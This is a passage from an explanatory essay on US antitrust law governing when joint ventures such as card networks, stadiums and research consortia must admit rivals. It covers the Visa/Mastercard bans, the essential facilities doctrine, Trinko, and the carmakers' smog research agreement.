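In Canada the networks stayed separate. When a Mastercard bank merged with a Visa bank there, Mastercard told the merged bank to choose between the networks and expelled it when it refused to leave Visa. In *National Bank of Canada v. Interbank Card Association* (1980), a federal court in New York upheld Mastercard's rule against belonging to both networks. Mastercard had adopted the rule on entering the Canadian market, to protect what the founding members had spent on starting up, and could enforce it for only eight years. Balto reported that Canadian shops paid card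 fees more than 40 percent lower on average than American shops, and that Canadians used credit cards about 60 percent more, although they had fewer cards.

Two disputes over cash machines ended with higher fees. In New England, a group of banks with few machines had formed a network called Yankee 24 to compete with BayBanks, which owned the largest single-company network in the country. BayBanks sued after Yankee 24 rejected its request to join. Yankee 24 settled by admitting BayBanks and promptly ended the discounts it had used to attract banks. Consumers' fees rose soon afterward.

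In Texas, a savings bank that belonged to the MPACT network threatened to bring a boycott claim against PULSE, a competing network of similar size. The Justice Department told PULSE in 1983 that it could lawfully admit the bank, because the added convenience for customers seemed to outweigh the loss of competition. Within six months, nearly every MPACT member had joined PULSE. MPACT dropped its discounts, and several banks raised their fees.

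Turning a rival away sometimes led to innovation. When Discover was new, Visa would not let it use the terminals that shops used to check customers' cards. Discover's owner, Sears, built its own electronic terminals, which many shops preferred, so Visa and Mastercard had to improve theirs.

These before-and-after accounts cannot rule out other causes. BayBanks's customers might have faced higher fees anyway, and Canadian and American banking differed in more ways than card membership. A later lawsuit in the Southern District of New York, *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A. Inc* (2001), tested part of the story about Visa and Mastercard. The government tried to prove that banks had held back innovation by helping to govern one network while issuing many of the other's cards. The court found that the government had not proved this. It thought that banks' issuing of both cards was at least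 as likely a cause of any such harm, but it did not have to decide. The government's own economist considered dual issuing good for competition overall, and prices to cardholders fell by 20 percent between 1984 and 1999, a period when most large banks issued both cards.

The cash-machine cases are better evidence about admission. In both, a competitor gained admission by suing or threatening to sue, and a network soon stopped offering discounts to attract banks.

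### Balto's test and its critics

Balto worried that ventures would admit rivals just to avoid the risk of triple damages, even when their customers would be worse off. He proposed that judges dismiss an excluded firm's claim before trial unless it meets three conditions:

1. The firm cannot build an alternative within a reasonable time, alone or with others. If the venture has less than half of the available demand, there is probably enough left to support a second one.
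2. The firm needs the venture's facility to compete effectively. A cost advantage does not count unless the firm is a relatively insignificant competitor without it.
3. The venture has market power.

BayBanks would have lost immediately because it had its own network. Balto's example of a claim that would survive involves two regional electronic payment clearing houses that excluded savings banks in the 1970s. The savings banks had too little business to support another clearing house, and the Federal Reserve subsidized the existing ones so heavily that nobody could compete with them. The clearing houses settled with the Justice Department by admitting the savings banks.

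Balto's test requires more than the Supreme Court has. He would require both market power and control of something essential before a jury could consider the claim, whereas *Northwest Wholesale* treated them as alternatives. *Associated Press* also conflicts with his test, because it did not require indispensability, but he called it a doubtful precedent. He pointed out that the excluded newspapers competed with AP's members but not with AP itself, and thought the Court would have reacted differently if a rival news agency had demanded to join.

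That second point is useful even without the rest of the test. Suppose two firms apply to join the smoke-alarm makers' testing laboratory, one that only makes alarms and one that runs its own laboratory. Admitting the first removes no competing laboratory, but the second may close its laboratory after joining, as MPACT's members abandoned their separate network in all but name. The argument for keeping ventures apart applies only to the second firm, or to one that would probably have built a laboratory if the members had turned it away.

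Balto argued that courts should judge a joint venture's refusal by roughly the same standard as a single company's, because the effect on the outsider is the same. Hovenkamp rejected this because a venture's members may suppress a product that a single owner would want to sell. In his example, General Motors' Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac divisions each sell 100 cars at a profit of $1 per car. Buick then invents something that raises its own sales to 130 and cuts the others' to 90 each. General Motors would welcome the invention, since total sales rise from 300 to 310. If the three were independent companies in a joint venture, Oldsmobile and Pontiac would each lose $10, and they could outvote Buick and ban the invention.

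The test could also dismiss some valid claims of the kind Krattenmaker and Salop described. A judge who asked only whether the excluded firm could still compete might never consider evidence that the firm's higher costs had let the members raise their prices.

### When Visa tied its own members' hands

In 1991 Visa adopted another by-law, under which any member that issued American Express or Discover cards would automatically lose its membership. Mastercard adopted a similar policy in 1996, a month after the head of American Express had publicly invited banks to issue its cards. Mastercard's policy made exceptions for Visa and for two smaller networks, Diners Club and JCB.

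According to the Justice Department's appeal brief, Mastercard's chief executive, Eugene Lockhart, told board members that they could not legislate a competitor away. He had outlined ways to compete instead, such as bringing out a premium card sooner. The U.S. board adopted the ban over six members' objections.

The government sued both networks, and the Southern District of New York struck down the bans. In *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A., Inc* (2003), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the ruling. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in *Visa U. S. A., Inc. v. United States* (2004).

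This time the courts looked at the networks as well as the issuers. Only four networks sold their services to banks and merchants, and Visa and Mastercard handled about 73 percent of the dollar volume. Large retailers testified that they could not refuse either card even if fees rose sharply. Both networks had raised fees without losing any merchants.

The government also had the evidence of harm that Sears had lacked. No bank in the continental United States would give up both Visa and Mastercard to issue American Express cards. Three banks would have issued them if the rules had allowed it. One of them, Banco Popular, already did so in Puerto Rico, where the bans did not apply. Lockhart testified that Mastercard would have had to speed up its premium card if its members could have offered American Express.

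Visa and Mastercard compared their bans to a contract in which Coca-Cola forbids its truckers to carry Pepsi. The Second Circuit answered that Coca-Cola is one company, while Visa and Mastercard were "consortiums of competitors". Each bank had promised the others not to compete in a way that the group considered harmful. The trial court had found that one purpose of the bans was to keep any bank from gaining an advantage over the rest by offering an American Express card.

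The networks also said the bans kept their members loyal. This was hard to believe, because Visa's members had issued Mastercards for decades and banks abroad issued American Express cards without any apparent damage to Visa or Mastercard.

### Refusing outsiders and restricting members

The Second Circuit did not mention the 1994 decision, and neither court's rulings bind the other. The results are still compatible, because Visa's refusal left Sears free to issue its own cards and sell them to anyone, while the bans cut American Express and Discover off from nearly every bank that might have issued their cards.

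The remedies would also have had opposite effects on competition. If Sears had won in 1994, the owner of one network would have become a member of another. The 2003 ruling only let banks choose whether to deal with American Express, which got no vote in Visa and no right to use its name. Visa and Mastercard had argued that banks with cards from four networks would blur the differences between the networks even more. The Southern District of New York replied that four networks would now compete for the banks' business instead of two.

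Hovenkamp applies the same distinction to research. Suppose Kodak, Polaroid and General Electric decide to develop a disposable flash cube for cameras. They invite Berkey, which declines but asks to join three years later, when most of the work has succeeded. Hovenkamp would let them refuse, because otherwise every company would wait as Berkey did. But suppose Polaroid starts work on an electronic flash by itself, and the other two vote to bar members from developing competing products. Polaroid must abandon either its invention or the venture. If the three companies dominate the field, the ban could keep a better technology off the market, so a court should examine it closely.

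Polaroid might misuse what it had learned from the flash-cube project. The other participants could protect themselves against that, but Hovenkamp would require them to use the least restrictive rule that works. His model is Atlas, a moving company that let its local agents take outside jobs as long as they did so through separate companies and without Atlas's name or equipment.

Some admission rules also restrict existing members. By-law 2.06 was written as a rule about applicants, but the trial judge in Utah found that it also prevented Visa members from launching cards of their own. A research venture's rule admitting only firms with no competing project may have the same effect, because a firm with such a project must drop it to join. The 1994 decision gives such a rule some support, but the members would also have to answer the objection that succeeded in 2003, that competitors had agreed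 to limit what each could do outside the venture.

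## Trinko and the limits of the essential facilities doctrine

In most of the cases so far, a group of competitors kept somebody out. From the 1970s, lower courts drew a broader rule from the St. Louis case, that whoever controls an essential facility must share it with rivals, and applied it to single companies as well. The U.S. Supreme Court never adopted this essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), it gave three reasons to be wary of forced sharing, but it distinguished the St. Louis and Associated Press cases because they involved groups. An excluded firm therefore usually has a better chance against a joint venture than against a single company that refuses it the same thing.

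### The promoters who needed a stadium

In 1965 a promoter named Hecht and several partners tried to bring an American Football League team to Washington, D.C. The Redskins already played there, at Robert F. Kennedy Stadium. Their lease barred the Armory Board, the public body that ran the stadium, from renting it to any other professional football team until 1990. The league would not seriously consider giving Hecht a team until he had a stadium, but the Redskins would not negotiate seriously about sharing theirs until he had a team.

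Hecht sued the Redskins and the board, and lost before a jury. In *Hecht v. Pro-Football, Inc.* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had refused to tell the jury about the essential facilities doctrine. This was the first decision to use that name, according to Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, an explainer on a technology trade group's blog. The court traced the idea to the St. Louis case and to *Otter Tail* (1973). In *Otter Tail*, the Supreme Court had held that an electric utility violated Section 2 by refusing to supply or transmit power to towns that wanted to run their own local systems.

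The court's definition favored outsiders. A facility counted as essential if building another would be economically infeasible and a newcomer would be severely handicapped without it, even if it was not indispensable. But the owner could refuse to share if sharing was impractical or would make it harder to serve its own customers adequately.

The trial judge had also required Hecht to prove that Washington could support two teams. The D.C. Circuit said the Redskins had to prove that the city could not. Fans had an interest in competition even if only one team would survive it, and the Redskins had no right to the city just because they got there first. Hecht did have to show that he was prepared to compete, because a firm that only hopes to enter a market cannot sue for damages. He could show this by, for example, having enough money and experience and taking concrete steps such as signing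 contracts.

### Four things to prove

The best-known version of the doctrine comes from a dispute over telephone lines. MCI sent long-distance calls between cities through microwave towers, but it needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers' telephones, and AT&T refused some of the connections. In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the jury's finding that this refusal was unlawful. It listed four things that a plaintiff must prove, citing *Hecht*. Applied to the stadium, they work like this:

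1. *A monopolist controls the essential facility.* The Redskins were Washington's only professional football team. They did not own the stadium, but their lease let them keep other teams out.
2. *A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.* Hecht presented evidence that no other stadium in the area was suitable, so he would have had to build one for a team that did not yet exist.
3. *The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.* The Redskins broke off talks in August 1966 without giving up their exclusive right. They said they would have negotiated if Hecht had had a team, but the court found this unconvincing because they knew he could not get one without a stadium.
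4. *Providing the facility is feasible.* Hecht had evidence that two teams could work out locker rooms, practice sessions and playing dates. Other evidence pointed the other way, so this was a question for the new jury.

AT&T's local network was an easier case for requiring access. It included millions of miles of cable and line, and regulators would not have let MCI build a wasteful second one. AT&T showed no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing to connect MCI, and in internal documents it discussed "buying time" through "delaying tactics".

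MCI also wanted to connect its lines to AT&T's long-distance lines, so that its customers could reach cities MCI did not serve. It lost this claim because the Seventh Circuit found too little evidence that AT&T had refused in order to monopolize. AT&T had pointed out that MCI had permission to build such lines itself.

Each of the four elements can be hard to apply. In a later case, the Seventh Circuit considered a basketball arena essential because building another would have cost too much relative to the deal at stake. On that reasoning, the same arena might be essential to a small promoter but not to a large one. Denial is also hard to define when the owner offers access at a price the rival thinks is too high.

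The U.S. Department of Justice made a more basic objection in *Competition And Monopoly*, a report it withdrew in 2009. The test does not explicitly require harm to competition, as opposed to harm to a competitor, and it does not clearly account for the owner's business reasons. A plaintiff could therefore satisfy all four elements without showing that customers are worse off.

### The ski ticket

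In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to adopt the doctrine. By 1967 the Aspen Skiing Company (Ski Co.) owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. In nearly every season since 1962, skiers had been able to buy a six-day ticket valid on all the mountains. The owners usually divided the money according to how many ticket holders used each mountain, which gave Highlands between 13.2 and 18.5 percent in each of the four seasons ending in 1977.

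In 1978 Ski Co. offered to continue the joint ticket only if Highlands accepted a fixed 12.5 percent of the revenue. One of Ski Co.'s directors later admitted that he had argued for making Highlands an offer it could not accept. Ski Co. complained that surveys of skiers were inaccurate, but when Highlands offered to pay for independent counters, Ski Co. refused to discuss it, and the joint ticket ended.

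Highlands then tried to put together its own ticket. Ski Co. would not sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. Ski Co. also rejected vouchers that Highlands had backed with money in a local bank, although Aspen's merchants accepted them at full value. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 percent in 1976–77 to 11 percent in 1980–81. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the court tripled.

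The appeals court upheld the award partly on the theory that the joint ticket was an essential facility. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed 8–0 but did not rely on that theory. It looked at how the refusal had affected skiers, Highlands and Ski Co. itself. Skiers liked the joint ticket, which in its last season had outsold Ski Co.'s own ticket nearly two to one. Companies in other ski areas that seemed competitive also sold shared tickets, which suggested that customers wanted them. Ski Co. had given up easy sales without a good business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was willing to lose money in the short run to weaken its rival.

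The Court stressed that Ski Co. had ended an arrangement that began when the mountains competed and had lasted for years, rather than just turning down a new proposal to cooperate. The case therefore offers little help to a firm that asks a monopolist to share something for the first time. The Court's emphasis on past cooperation may also make monopolists reluctant to start cooperating, since they could be sued for stopping. The U.S. Department of Justice heard this warning at its hearings and concluded that the end of past cooperation should generally not carry much weight.

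### Areeda's complaint

Phillip Areeda, a leading antitrust scholar, attacked the doctrine in a 1989 article, *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles*. As the U.S. Department of Justice quotes him, he called it "less a doctrine than an epithet". Calling something essential implies that its owner has lost the usual right to keep it from others, but does not explain why. Areeda thought courts should make a monopolist give rivals access only in very exceptional cases, and only if they could explain the duty and supervise it adequately.

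Supervising an order to share is a serious problem because the order has little effect without a price. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in a 1990 case how a court could find a fair price for a monopolist's product when there is no other supplier's price to compare. A court trying to estimate the competitive price would have to study costs and demand like a regulator, and do so again whenever either changed.

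Some experts at the department's hearings thought critics exaggerated the difficulty of devising a remedy. If a monopolist already sells to other customers, a court can use the terms of those sales as a benchmark. Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objected to making every refusal legal just because the remedy was difficult. The department nevertheless concluded that lawsuits over simple refusals by a single company should play no meaningful part in enforcing Section 2.

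The benchmark works well in a case like *Aspen Skiing*, where the tickets had a retail price, but it does not help in one like *Trinko*, where the owner had never sold anyone what its rivals wanted.

### The case against Verizon

A 1996 federal law required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. In late 1999, competitors of Verizon, the established company in New York, complained that it was not filling many of the orders they placed for their customers. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A New York law firm that bought local service from AT&T then sued Verizon under Section 2, claiming that Verizon had discriminated against its rivals' orders to discourage customers from switching.

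All nine justices agreed that the suit failed. Three of them would have dismissed it simply because the law firm's injury derived from AT&T's. The other six joined an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who gave three reasons why courts should be very cautious about forcing a company to share:

1. *Investment.* A company has less reason to build something valuable if it will have to share it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own.
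2. *Judges' abilities.* Courts would have to set prices, quantities and other terms, and they are poor central planners.
3. *Collusion.* Competitors forced to negotiate with each other may end up colluding, which the Court called "the supreme evil of antitrust".

Scalia described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under Section 2. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance to share did not suggest that it was sacrificing profits to hurt a rival. Ski Co. had refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the retail price, while Verizon was reluctant to sell at a price that regulators had based on cost. Ski Co. also already sold lift tickets to the public, whereas Verizon had to design new systems to lease out pieces of its network.

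The U.S. Supreme Court said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it here". The doctrine would not have helped the law firm anyway, because it applies only if the facility's owner denies access, and the 1996 law already gave Verizon's rivals access. This surprised people who, as Project DISCO recounts, had thought the Court endorsed the doctrine long before.

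Regulation also weakened the claim because regulators had already investigated and penalized Verizon, so an antitrust suit would have added little. The Court said that antitrust law is more valuable where no regulator does the same job, and cited *Silver*, the case of the dealer who lost his telephone lines. A company in an unregulated industry could not rely on this part of the opinion, but the three general reasons would still protect it.

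### Footnote 3

The law firm had also relied on the St. Louis and Associated Press cases. Scalia dealt with them in two sentences, in footnote 3. He wrote that they involved "concerted action", which raises greater concerns about competition. He also wrote that courts can remedy it without estimating what a free market would do, by "simply requiring that the outsider be granted nondiscriminatory admission to the club".

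For joint ventures, this footnote is the most important passage in the decision. Without it, a venture could argue that an outsider must meet the narrow exception in *Aspen Skiing*, for instance by showing that the members used to share with the outsider and then stopped. The footnote lets the outsider rely on the older cases under Section 1 instead.

The law firm had also asked for equal treatment, in the form of a court order forbidding Verizon from giving rivals worse terms than it gave itself. But a single company does not charge itself for using its own network, so a judge would have had to work out a price and then check thousands of orders. Members of a venture, by contrast, have usually agreed on what each pays and receives. If five smoke-alarm makers each pay $100,000 a year for their shared laboratory, a judge can order them to admit a sixth at the same price.

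This answers Scalia's second reason but not the first. The alarm makers may be as unwilling as Verizon to pay for something they will have to share, and the footnote does not mention investment. They can still object to free-riding under the rule of reason, as Visa did against Sears. The third reason applies differently because the alarm makers already negotiate with one another. A court order would not start those talks, but it would add a competitor to them.

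The footnote also makes the remedy sound easier than it was. The St. Louis railroads were still fighting over charges ten years after the final decree. Equal terms are harder to define if the members contribute different things, such as staff, equipment or secret designs. An outsider that wants to use the laboratory without joining may be asking for something that has no price yet, which was also the problem in *Trinko*.

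Scalia's footnote explains why the older cases did not help the law firm. It does not set a rule for when a group must admit outsiders, because no joint venture was before the Court. An outsider still has to meet the conditions in *Northwest Wholesale* or prove harm under the rule of reason.

### When a company is still a group

The members of a venture have a strong reason to present it as a single company. If a court agreed, Section 1 would not apply to the venture's own decisions, and an excluded firm would have to prove monopolization and overcome *Trinko*. The football teams in *American Needle* made this argument and lost.

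The U.S. Supreme Court admitted that decisions by the teams' licensing company were a closer question than decisions the teams made directly. The company was a separate corporation with its own managers, and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. But each team still owned its own name and logo, and licensing decisions in effect needed the support of more than a simple majority of the teams. Each team could weigh its own profits as well as the company's, so it might want the company to turn down a profitable deal that would help a rival sell more caps.

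In 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court also looked past the corporate form of Sealy, a mattress company, to the several manufacturers who controlled it. Sealy licensed its trademark to them and gave each one its own territory. In *American Needle*, the Court listed the Associated Press and the St. Louis terminal association as further examples. If sharing profits through a company were enough to avoid Section 1, any cartel could set one up to sell its members' products. Such a company might even work better than an ordinary cartel, because members would find it harder to cheat on one another.

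Some ventures may still count as single firms for some decisions. The government had proposed a test for when a venture's owners could not conspire. They had to have "effectively merged" part of their operations, so that they no longer competed and could not compete in that part, and the restraint could not significantly affect competition between them elsewhere. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt this test. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the range of decisions protected in this way is unclear and may be narrow.

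Suppose the smoke-alarm makers turn their laboratory into a corporation and its board rejects a newcomer. If the owners choose the board, the rejection looks like an agreement among competitors, because each owner may sell more alarms without the newcomer, even though the laboratory loses a fee. The owners could reply that the corporation owns the laboratory's equipment and test results, whereas each football team owned its own logo. That difference is real, but the owners would still have separate interests in selling alarms, and under the government's test the effect on those sales would count against them. They would have a better argument if the corporation were choosing a furnace supplier, because that choice would not affect competition between them.

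If no alarm maker owned the laboratory, chose its board or had a say in whom it served, its refusal to test the newcomer's alarms would normally be a single firm's decision. The newcomer would then have to sue under Section 2, unless it could show that the laboratory had agreed with an alarm maker to keep it out.

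## Research ventures: the smog agreement, official guidance and economic tests

The ventures in the earlier cases carried trains or payments, gathered news or tested products. A research venture produces knowledge, so an outsider is asking for something different. A bridge or a stadium can serve only so many users, but any number of firms can use the same discovery. They don't have to join the venture to use it, because the members can publish or license what they find. Once members share knowledge, though, they cannot take it back, and they may have funded the research to keep the results to themselves.

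Firms are also more tempted to wait. Suppose a project costs each founder $10 million and has a one in four chance of succeeding. To break even on average, each founder needs success to be worth $40 million. A firm that joins for $10 million after the project succeeds pays the same amount as each founder but avoids the risk of losing it on a failed project.

### The carmakers' agreement on smog

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars were a major cause of smog. On July 1, 1955, the large American carmakers agreed to work on the problem together. They licensed their pollution-control patents to one another and exchanged technical data through a committee of their trade association. Real (1973), a federal judge in Los Angeles, recounted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that they also agreed not to publish their data or offer a pollution-control device to the public unless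 all of them consented.

In 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association under Section 1. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. It focused on a connector, developed by General Motors, that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The connector cost the buyer $5 to $10, and all cars had it starting with the 1963 models. States and cities alleged in their own lawsuits that the carmakers could have installed such systems starting with the 1960 models.

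The government also accused the companies of eliminating competition in buying patents from others, which would have hurt independent inventors. If General Motors bid too little for a better filter, the inventor could normally offer it to Ford, but that wouldn't help if the carmakers had agreed on what the patent was worth.

In the rest of the case, the states and cities complained that the carmakers had held one another back. They conceded before Real that the carmakers had not conspired to stop other companies from making or selling pollution devices. The carmakers answered that they would have made less progress separately. Real called the results of their cooperation "less than spectacular" and found that some companies had used the agreement for selfish ends, but said that licensing patents to one another was not illegal in itself.

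### What the settlement gave outsiders

The carmakers settled after eight months of negotiation. States, cities and other would-be plaintiffs wanted them to admit liability, which would have helped later claims for triple damages, but the companies refused. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement anyway in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), so no court in that case decided whether the 1955 agreement broke the law.

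The decree limited cooperation among the existing members rather than adding new ones. According to a summary published with a later order in the case, it barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

Outsiders received the results of past research. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which restated the decree, set out what they could get:

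- Anyone could request a free license to make, use or sell pollution-control devices under the patents that the carmakers had shared through the 1955 agreement, if the patents or applications dated from before October 29, 1969. A licensee paid only those royalties that the carmaker itself owed to somebody else.
- The carmakers could not use matching foreign patents to stop a licensee from making devices in the United States for sale abroad, or from making them abroad for sale in the United States.
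- A licensee could still challenge a patent's validity.
- The trade association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of listed technical reports that the carmakers had prepared or exchanged in the two years before the original decree.

The list of reports runs to more than twenty pages. It includes a General Motors paper on using charcoal to capture fuel vapor and a Ford paper on ceramic exhaust reactors. Toyota, Nissan, Renault and Mercedes-Benz also contributed, so the exchange of information extended well beyond the four defendants.

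These terms gave outsiders free licenses to the results of past research but nothing from later research. Outsiders could not join the carmakers' committees or ask their engineers for help, and a license to build a device is less useful to a company that does not know how to manufacture it cheaply. The zero price would be hard to defend as a general rule for research ventures, because it gives the founders nothing for their risk. It makes more sense as part of a settlement reached after the companies had done the research and the government had accused them of delaying its use.

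The government later changed its mind about cooperation, and in August 1981 it agreed with the carmakers to relax the decree. The judge, Curtis (1981), set the deal aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* because the Justice Department had skipped the procedures that federal law requires for such a change. The version he approved a year later allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful, but still banned agreements to delay installing devices and agreements not to file individual statements with regulators. The carmakers had to send the department copies of certain agreements, such as those restricting publicity about research. This version expired after five years.

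People harmed by smog sought broader remedies. In Tausend, Dwyer and Atkins (1970), *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, fifteen states asked the U.S. Supreme Court to make the carmakers pay for an accelerated research program to develop effective controls or a pollution-free engine. In the lower court, other plaintiffs wanted the companies to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Judge Real dismissed those claims in 1973. He held that a court can use its antitrust powers to restore competition but not to clean the air, which was a matter for nuisance law.

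Under his approach, an outsider that wants the members' safety research would have to show that withholding it reduced competition, even if sharing it with every manufacturer would mean fewer people were hurt.

### What Congress and the agencies said

In its 1980 guide to research joint ventures, the Justice Department recognized that companies often have sensible reasons for joint research, such as the size or risk of a project or the "complementary nature of the cooperating firms". The last reason gives members some support for choosing partners by what they can contribute. For example, a company that knows a great deal about sensors can offer more to a smoke-alarm project than one that knows only what the members already know.

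Companies still worried about lawsuits, and in 1984 Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act. The act requires courts to judge a research venture by its reasonableness, and in some circumstances it makes a losing plaintiff pay the defendants' legal fees. If the venture has registered with the government, the act also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. It does not make the venture immune from antitrust law, give it a right to exclude competitors, or prevent a court from ordering it to change its rules.

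If an excluded firm can prove $10 million in lost profits, registration reduces its award from $30 million to $10 million. The risk of paying the other side's legal fees may also discourage a firm with a doubtful claim. A firm that mainly wants to join the venture loses less, because it can still ask a court to order its admission.

The act's history suggests that Congress did not mean to change the standard for exclusion. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, reports that both houses passed their bills with no votes against. Supporters blamed fear of triple damages for weak research spending and wanted American companies to compete better abroad. A Commerce Department official testified that no major company's lawyer would let its chief executive take the risk. But the sponsors repeatedly said that the act clarified the law and did not revise it.

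Wright treated excluding competitors and including too many of them as separate effects that a court has to weigh. He was not convinced that the act had removed the uncertainty, and he suggested amendments to limit the anticompetitive risks. One would have limited how far a venture could restrict the distribution of its results, which would have helped outsiders without making them members. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 but did not create a general right of access.

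The 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which did not cover effects on outside rivals, had a separate safety zone for research. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice would normally not challenge a collaboration for its effect on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A venture that admitted every rival would have left no such efforts outside, so it could not have used the safety zone, although it might still have been lawful.

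The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and in 2026 asked for public comment on possible new guidance. The withdrawal did not affect the 1984 act, which only Congress can repeal.

### The supplier that lost the contract

A software lawsuit shows what an outsider has to prove against a registered research venture, although this outsider wanted to sell to the venture, not join it. In May 1988 Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and other computer makers formed the Open Software Foundation, partly to develop a version of the Unix operating system that could compete with the one AT&T and Sun Microsystems were building together.

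In 1989 the foundation decided to include security software of a particular grade, which only three companies were producing. One was AT&T, the foundation's competitor. The other two, Addamax and SecureWare, submitted bids, and a panel of experts appointed by the foundation chose SecureWare. Addamax sued, claiming it had lost for reasons unrelated to price or quality. It also argued that the whole foundation was an illegal venture to influence the market for operating systems.

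Addamax lost at trial because the judge found that the foundation had not been a material cause of its business failure. In *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* (1998), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the decision. It noted that the foundation's registration under the 1984 act did not bear directly on the appeal. It also thought that the rule of reason, not the per se rule, should apply to a venture deciding what to buy for a new product it was developing.

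The case shows that an excluded firm's claim can fail for lack of causation. A company that applied to join and was rejected would have the same problem if its products were already failing, or if it could not have used the research in time. The case does not settle when a research venture must admit a competitor.

### How missing research raises a rival's costs

Suppose building codes begin to require smoke alarms that ignore cooking smoke. An ordinary alarm costs $10 to make. Five companies develop a suitable sensor together, which adds $1 to the cost of each of their alarms. An outsider that cannot use their research has to use a clumsier design that adds $3, so its alarms cost $13 to make while the five companies' cost $11.

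Exclusion hurts the outsider but may not hurt customers. If the five members keep undercutting one another, the price will stay close to $11 with or without the outsider. If they do not compete hard, they can charge almost $13 before the outsider can undercut them. With the sensor design, it could undercut any price above $11. Exclusion could therefore cost customers anywhere from nothing to about $2 an alarm, depending on how hard the members compete with one another.

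Even $2 would not settle the matter, because the members might not have developed the sensor if they had expected to share it with everyone, and every alarm would then cost $13. Economists who have proposed rules for these cases disagree mainly about who should have to prove what when the effects are this uncertain.

### Three proposed rules

In 1996 the economists Dennis Carlton and Steven Salop proposed rules for ventures that supply their members with something they need, as the sensor project does. They started from the premise that competitors can use a joint venture to suppress competition in ways unrelated to making its product efficiently. Chang, Evans and Schmalensee describe the proposal in detail in *Some Economic Principles for Guiding Antitrust Policy Towards Joint Ventures* (1997), a reply funded by Visa.

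Carlton and Salop would make exclusion automatically lawful if a full merger between the members and the excluded firms would not be expected to raise prices higher than if the venture admitted those firms. This would protect a small venture that turned away small applicants. Exclusion would be automatically unlawful if the members jointly had market power over both the research and the final product, and had no efficiency or competitive justification for excluding the outsider. The outsider would also have to show an injury of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent. In the remaining cases, a court would compare harms and benefits.

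Hovenkamp would first ask whether the exclusion helps the members fix prices, and condemn it if it does. If not, the outsider would have to show that the exclusion raises prices or reduces output in some market. The members could then defend it by proving that it increases the venture's output, or that admitting latecomers would substantially discourage similar future ventures. Against the second defense, the outsider could still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would reduce free-riding by latecomers.

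Chang and colleagues would make the outsider prove significant harm to customers. Even then, they think a court should order admission only in the exceptional situations where it would break up a single company or make that company share an essential facility. Their rule is close to Balto's test for payment networks.

The rules could produce three different results for the smoke-alarm makers. Suppose the five sell 90 percent of alarms, have the only good sensor, and cannot explain why they rejected the outsider. Carlton and Salop would condemn the exclusion. Hovenkamp would first want evidence that the exclusion made alarms more expensive or harder to get. Chang and colleagues would also want that evidence, and would normally refuse to order admission if the outsider could still compete with its $13 alarm.

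### Where the economists disagree

Chang and colleagues argue that a joint venture's property deserves the same protection as a single company's, because otherwise competitors that might have cooperated will merge or do nothing. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court later rejected this comparison as a general rule, treating refusals to deal by groups as a greater concern than refusals by one company. But the Court did not answer their point about incentives, which is strongest in research because so many projects fail.

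They also object that a duty to admit rivals once a venture becomes powerful would have perverse effects. A venture might stay small to avoid the duty, even if more members would make it more efficient. If it did become powerful, the duty would make it larger still. This is a fair criticism of compulsory admission, but a court could avoid much of the problem by ordering the members to license their results.

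The argument over who must prove what is harder to resolve. Chang and colleagues want the outsider to prove harm first because economists can measure price increases better than the benefits of cooperation. This may be true of credit cards, which have years of data on fees and transactions. But Hovenkamp points out that for an invention nobody has sold yet, a court would have to predict both its cost and the demand for it. If the outsider must prove harm precisely, it may lose because the research is new. He would therefore have courts assume that significant losses are possible when a dominant venture bans its members from developing competing products, and look closely at the venture's defense. He did not extend that assumption to every refusal to admit a new member.

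Members often defend excluding a competitor by saying that admitting it would make the industry less competitive. Carlton and Salop were skeptical, because members usually profit from weaker competition and so would have a reason to admit the competitor. Chang and colleagues replied that a new member may bring drawbacks, such as slower decisions, that outweigh this gain. Carlton and Salop are right to doubt the members' motives, but customers may still be better off if the rejected company starts a second research project. A court should not ignore that effect just because the members are unlikely to care about it.

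Commentators agree more about latecomers. Hovenkamp would let a research venture turn away a company that had declined to share the risk. Chang and colleagues cite William Pratt, James Sonda and Mark Racanelli, who wanted courts to examine exclusion from payment networks closely but accepted that two firms developing a computer chip could refuse two others that applied after the work was done. A company that was never invited, or that the founders rejected at the start, has a better claim to admission because it did not choose to wait.

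### Research ventures and collusion

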